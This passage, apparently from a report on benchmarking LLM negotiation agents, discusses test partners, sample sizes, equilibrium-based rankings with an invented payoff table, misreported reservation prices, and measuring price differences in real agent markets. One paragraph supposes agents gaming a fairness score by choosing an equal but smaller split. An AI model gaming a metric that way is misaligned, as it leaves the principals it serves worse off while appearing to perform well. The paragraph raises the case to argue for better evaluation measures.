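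Some partners should be deliberately exploitative, such as an extortioner, a seller who invents rival offers, or one who opens very high and concedes slowly. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with greedy and hostile agents in negotiations among several parties. An agent got more when it was greedy than when it was cooperative, and an agent got less when another agent targeted it. In the ordinary version of the game, DeepSeek's models reached agreement almost every time, so the agreement rate no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

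A benchmark also needs partners that are easy to exploit, such as one that always cooperates or one that accepts any price that leaves it even a small gain. These partners show what an agent does when nothing stops it from taking more.

Testers should record each offer as well as the final deal. Cosentino and colleagues warn that it is easy to read too much into outcomes alone, and a record of concessions can reveal a weakness before a tougher partner finds it.

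Outside options should vary and have exact prices, which Shah and colleagues' prompts didn't give. A clearer test would give the seller of the $40 item no other offer in some negotiations and an $80 offer in others. An agent that accepts $70 when it has the $80 offer loses the seller $10.

Finally, each condition needs enough repetitions. If half the deals split 80–20 and half 20–80, shares have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average then has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points with 30 deals and about 3 points with 400. Comparing two conditions takes more data. With 100 deals in each, the margin on the difference is about 8 points. Swapping which company's model was the seller moved Liang and Xu's splits by 7 to 18 points, so a sample of that size could miss the smallest shifts.

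Ten negotiations over the same item are weaker evidence than ten over different items, because the agents may make the same mistake every time. Testers should use many items, run several negotiations over each, and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole items. CoopEval (Tewolde et al.) ran each combination of models only three times, so it bases its conclusions on aggregated results.

A test like this is practical if each new model faces a fixed panel instead of every other model. With five partners, two roles, three outside options and 100 repetitions, each new model would need 3,000 negotiations, less than a third of the number in Liang and Xu's study.

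### Evaluating negotiators at an equilibrium

A model's average score depends on which opponents the testers included. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues instead ask how agents perform in a population where no user would gain by switching to a different agent. Their agents divide a set of items that each side values differently. The researchers treat each LLM as one strategy in a "meta-game", in which each player chooses only which agent to send.

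The method starts with each agent's average payoff against every other agent and against itself. From this table, the researchers find the equilibria of the meta-game, each of which may consist of one agent or a mixture. They then evaluate the agents at equilibrium, using total welfare and two other measures:

- **Regret:** how much less an agent earns than the best available choice would earn against the equilibrium population.
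- **Envy-freeness:** whether each side likes its own items at least as much as it would like the other side's.

Envy-freeness avoids comparing one party's satisfaction with another's, because each party judges both bundles by its own values.

An invented example with three agents shows why the result can differ from a simple average. Tough demands $54 of the $60 surplus, Firm insists on about half, and Soft accepts almost anything. Talks between two tough agents, or between a tough one and a firm one, often fail. The table gives the row agent's average gain across both roles:

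| | Against Tough | Against Firm | Against Soft | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | $12 | $15 | $54 | $27 |
| **Firm** | $15 | $30 | $33 | $26 |
| **Soft** | $6 | $27 | $30 | $21 |

The only equilibrium is for everyone to use Firm, even though Tough has the highest average. Firm earns more than Soft against every opponent, so nobody has a reason to send Soft. Once Soft is gone, Firm also earns more than Tough against both remaining opponents. When everyone uses Firm, each side gains $30. A user who switched to Tough would get only $15, a regret of $15.

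Tough's high average comes entirely from exploiting Soft. If the testers added a second copy of Soft, Tough's lead over Firm would grow from $1 to $6, even though neither agent had changed. The equilibrium would stay the same. CoopEval includes a ranking method called deviation ratings partly because adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the ranking.

However, a result at equilibrium can miss exploitation because the exploited agents are no longer in the population. Every sale in the all-Firm population splits the gains evenly, but soft agents may stay in a real market for years if their users, like the participants in Project Deal, don't notice that their agent is weaker. A game can also have several equilibria with different splits. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of pairings beside any result at equilibrium.

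### Private limits, gamed scores and unequal targets

Surplus shares depend on reservation prices, which people have reasons to misreport. Suppose the seller of the $40 item claims it cost her $64. At a price of $70, her share appears to be 17% when it is really 50%, so she seems to be getting a bad deal.

The limit in an agent's instructions is better evidence than a survey answer, because a false limit can make the agent turn down a good deal. For example, an agent that believes the item cost $64 will turn down $60. But a seller may accept that risk in the hope of a higher price.

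On a small sample of items, researchers could use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. The seller names her lowest price, and the researchers draw a price at random. If the random price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the random price. Otherwise she keeps the item. Her answer can't raise the price she gets, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If her true lowest price is $40 but she says $64, she misses a $10 gain when the draw is $50.

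Agents might also game a fairness score by splitting a smaller surplus equally. Suppose two agents can choose between a contract that gives them gains of $100 and $60 and one that gives them $40 each. The equal contract gets a perfect equality score but leaves both principals worse off, so developers who train agents on equality alone would be rewarding the worse contract. The loss shows up in efficiency, which falls from 100% to 50%, and in the worst-off party's gain, which falls from $60 to $40.

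Another objection is that an equal split may be the wrong target. A seller with a real offer of $80 shouldn't have to accept $70 to make a benchmark's split even, and an agent working for her should get her a good price. The scheme therefore reports shares without setting a pass mark. Testers can compare the shares with whatever reference suits the situation, and check whether one side's share rises when its position improves.

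Testers can also look for bias without deciding what is fair. If two copies of a model bargain as buyer and seller with the same information, equally good alternatives and an equal chance of going first, neither role justifies a consistent advantage. If sellers still average 70% of the surplus, the model is biased towards sellers in that setting.

### Measuring division in real markets

The operator of a real market seldom knows either side's reservation price, but it can still measure whether some agents get better prices by assigning agents at random and comparing prices for the same item, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. The difference is money that moves from one principal to another.

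Comparing average prices for only the items that sold can make the stronger agent look worse. Suppose a weak agent and a strong agent each try to sell the same ten chairs. The weak agent sells the five best for $80 each and fails to sell the rest. The strong agent sells those five for $85 each and the other five for $45 each. Its average sale price is $65, compared with the weak agent's $80, even though it did better on every chair. Market operators should therefore compare prices item by item and publish the fraction of items that sold.

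A large company could run a similar experiment. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers. A buyer with that many suppliers could randomly assign them to agents with different models or instructions, then compare how contract terms change from the previous year. The results would show how much money the choice of agent moves between the company and its suppliers, but not whether the original terms were fair.

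Past offers can also put a lower bound on each side's gain. If a buyer has made a binding offer of $90 for the same item elsewhere, he presumably values it at $90 or more. If the seller has offered it to someone else for $50, her minimum price is presumably $50 or less. When they trade at $80, the buyer gains at least $10 and the seller at least $30. These bounds show that both sides benefited, but they don't determine each side's share, because either side's real gain could be much larger.

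Agents in the same market also affect each other. A strong agent that buys the best bike leaves a worse selection for everyone else, which can exaggerate the difference between strong and weak agents. Running separate markets with different proportions of strong agents would show how large this effect is. Individual users can't make any of these measurements, so market operators would need to publish their results or give researchers access to their records.
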